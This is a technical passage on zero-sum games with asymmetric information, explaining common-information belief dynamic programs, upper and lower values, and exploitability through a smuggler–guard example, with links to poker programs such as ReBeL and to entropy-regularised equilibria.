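Zero-sum games allow a different use of a single belief. Suppose team 1 wants to minimise an expected cost J, and team 2 wants to maximise it. The upper value is the lowest cost that team 1 can guarantee whatever team 2 does, and the lower value is the highest cost that team 2 can guarantee whatever team 1 does:

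upper value = min over g^1 of max over g^2 of J(g^1, g^2)

lower value = max over g^2 of min over g^1 of J(g^1, g^2)

If a zero-sum game's upper and lower values are equal, they are called the value of the game. Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, use a common-information belief to compute the value, or to bound the upper and lower values if they differ. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, extend this to competing teams.

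They replace each team with a virtual player, much like the coordinator in a team problem. A virtual player sees the common information and all the past prescriptions of both sides. In this virtual game every deviation is public, so both sides can update the same belief correctly. The upper value comes from the program

V_t(π) = min over γ^1 of max over γ^2 of E[ c_t + V_{t+1}(η_t(π, γ^1, γ^2, Z_{t+1})) ],

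where c_t is the cost in period t. Swapping min and max gives the program for the lower value.

Making deviations public changes the game, but Kartik and colleagues prove that the values of the two games have the following order:

lower value of the original ≤ lower value of the virtual game ≤ upper value of the virtual game ≤ upper value of the original

Suppose team 1 uses its best strategy from the original game and ignores what it can now see of team 2's prescriptions. Under the upper value, team 2 can already choose its best response to team 1's strategy, so it could work out team 1's prescriptions and gains nothing by seeing them. Team 1 can therefore guarantee a cost in the virtual game at least as low as in the original, and the same argument applies to team 2.

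If the original game has a value, all four numbers are equal. Finite games between two individuals who forget nothing have a value. If team members randomise independently, an equilibrium between the teams may not exist. In that case, the programs give only bounds.

Kartik and colleagues use an example to show how a team has to balance signalling against secrecy. Adding an adversary to the bit-guessing team creates the same tension. Agent 1 sees the bit X and chooses a public action A, now at no cost. Agent 2 and the adversary then both guess X. The team earns 1 if agent 2 is right and loses L if the adversary is right. Agent 1 also has a secret random bit K, and agent 2 has a copy of K that is correct with probability 0.9.

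| Agent 1's prescription | Agent 2 is right | Adversary is right | Team's payoff | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: A = X | 1 | 1 | 1 − L | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mask: A = X if K = 0, and 1 − X if K = 1 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.9 − L/2 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Always 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1 − L)/2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Copying is better when L is below 0.2, and masking is better above that. After a masked action, the common-information belief still assigns probability one half to X = 1. But the belief also describes how X and K are related given A, and agent 2 can use this relationship because it has a copy of K.

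### Why the strategies can still be exploited

A strategy for the virtual game may not work in the original, where rivals can change their prescriptions in secret. Suppose a smuggler secretly takes a bridge or a tunnel, and then a guard searches one of them. The smuggler earns 3 for getting through by the bridge, 1 by the tunnel, and nothing if caught. The guard loses whatever the smuggler earns.

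Let q be the probability, in the shared belief, that the smuggler took the bridge. If the guard searches the bridge, the smuggler expects 1 − q. If the guard searches the tunnel, the smuggler expects 3q. The guard chooses the search that gives the smuggler less:

V_2(q) = min(1 − q, 3q)

This is highest at q = 1/4, where it is 3/4, so in the virtual game the smuggler announces a probability of 1/4 for the bridge and expects 3/4. The original game has the same value, and the smuggler can use the same strategy there.

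A program that works out the guard's strategy from the belief alone can produce a bad one. When q = 1/4, searching the bridge and searching the tunnel are equally good, so the program might produce a strategy of always searching the tunnel. This does no harm in the virtual game, because the guard would know if the smuggler switched to the bridge. In the original game, the smuggler can switch secretly and earn 3 every time.

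To prevent this, the guard must search the bridge with the probability r that makes the smuggler indifferent. This requires 3(1 − r) = r, so r = 3/4. Like Bob's probability of 11/12 in his game with Alice, this number comes from the other player's earlier choice, not from the belief.

Kartik and colleagues identify games in which the program does give one side a safe strategy. In these games, only that side's choices affect how the shared belief evolves, so the other side can't make the belief wrong by deviating. In our example, this applies to the smuggler, whose choice determines q, but not to the guard. Kartik and Nayyar had earlier found an equilibrium strategy for a player who knows the state and both players' actions and observations, and whose rival may have only partial information.

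We can also find both sides' strategies by tracking what the informed player expects in each private situation. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) does this for a game in continuous time. Two players watch a randomly moving number that starts between 0 and 1. Either can stop the game, and otherwise it ends when the number reaches 0 or 1. At each moment, both would rather the other stopped first. The player who pays at the end knows in advance whether the number will reach 0 or 1, but the player who receives the payment doesn't.

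In the equilibrium, an informed player who knows that the number will reach 1 sometimes stops when it is at its highest value so far. An informed player who knows that it will reach 0 never stops. If the game continues after the number has been at its highest value so far, the uninformed player therefore becomes more confident that it will reach 0, and is willing to stop earlier. The uninformed player's belief depends only on the current number and its highest value so far.

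De Angelis and colleagues compute the informed player's expected payoff in each of the two cases. The value of the game is the average of these payoffs, weighted by the belief. In the smuggling game, the corresponding payoffs are 3(1 − r) on the bridge and r in the tunnel. At q = 1/4, their weighted average is 3/4 whatever r is, but the smuggler is willing to randomise only if the two payoffs are equal.

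This distinction also explains the difficulty with the 2018 theorem that every zero-sum game has a compressed equilibrium. According to the proof, the payoffs from the next period onwards are continuous in the shared belief because the game has a unique value. In the smuggling game, the average payoff is continuous, but the backward procedure uses separate payoffs, such as that of a smuggler who took the bridge, which drops from 3 to 0 as q passes 1/4.

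The smuggling game still has a compressed equilibrium, because the guard can search the bridge with probability 3/4 when q = 1/4. Alice and Bob's games have no compressed equilibrium for some values of c, as we saw. The theorem fails even under the full-support assumptions, because the hidden-action version of Alice and Bob's game satisfies them if we don't show Alice X_2, which she can work out anyway.

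### Public belief states in game-playing programs

Computer scientists who write programs for games such as poker call this kind of shared belief a public belief state. ReBeL, from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), learned to estimate the values of these states by playing against itself, and searched ahead from them to choose its moves. The method assumes that the players' policies are common knowledge, as in the virtual game. Kartik and colleagues remark that combining learning with search works very well in practice, but that researchers need to understand it better in theory.

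Poker is close to the model with public actions and independent private states. Bets are public, though the players' hands aren't quite independent, because they come from the same deck. Let D(h^1, h^2) be the probability of dealing the two hands, and let r^i(h^i) be the probability that player i would have made the observed bets with hand h^i. The shared belief is proportional to

D(h^1, h^2) · r^1(h^1) · r^2(h^2).

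When player 1 conditions on its own hand, r^1(h^1) is a constant and cancels. An unexpected bluff therefore doesn't distort player 1's belief about the opponent, though it can mislead the opponent about player 1's hand.

A poker program can still have the guard's problem, because several moves may be equally good given the belief while only certain mixtures of them are safe. In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023), Sokota and colleagues address this gap between values and strategies by slightly changing the players' objectives to give them an added incentive to randomise. They show that certain equilibria of these regularised games are the same whether or not the players announce their policies. These equilibria can be made as close as we like to Nash equilibria.

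The smuggling game shows how this can work. Suppose the guard receives a small bonus, equal to τ times the entropy of its search strategy, which is a measure of how random it is. For each belief q, the guard then has exactly one best probability of searching the bridge:

r = 1/(1 + e^{(1 − 4q)/τ})

If τ = 0.1, the smuggler's best choice in the virtual game is to take the bridge with probability about 0.277 instead of 0.25. At this belief, the formula gives r = 3/4, so the guard can now find the safe strategy from the belief alone. In the original game, the smuggler's new strategy guarantees only about 0.72 instead of 0.75, but this loss disappears as τ approaches zero.
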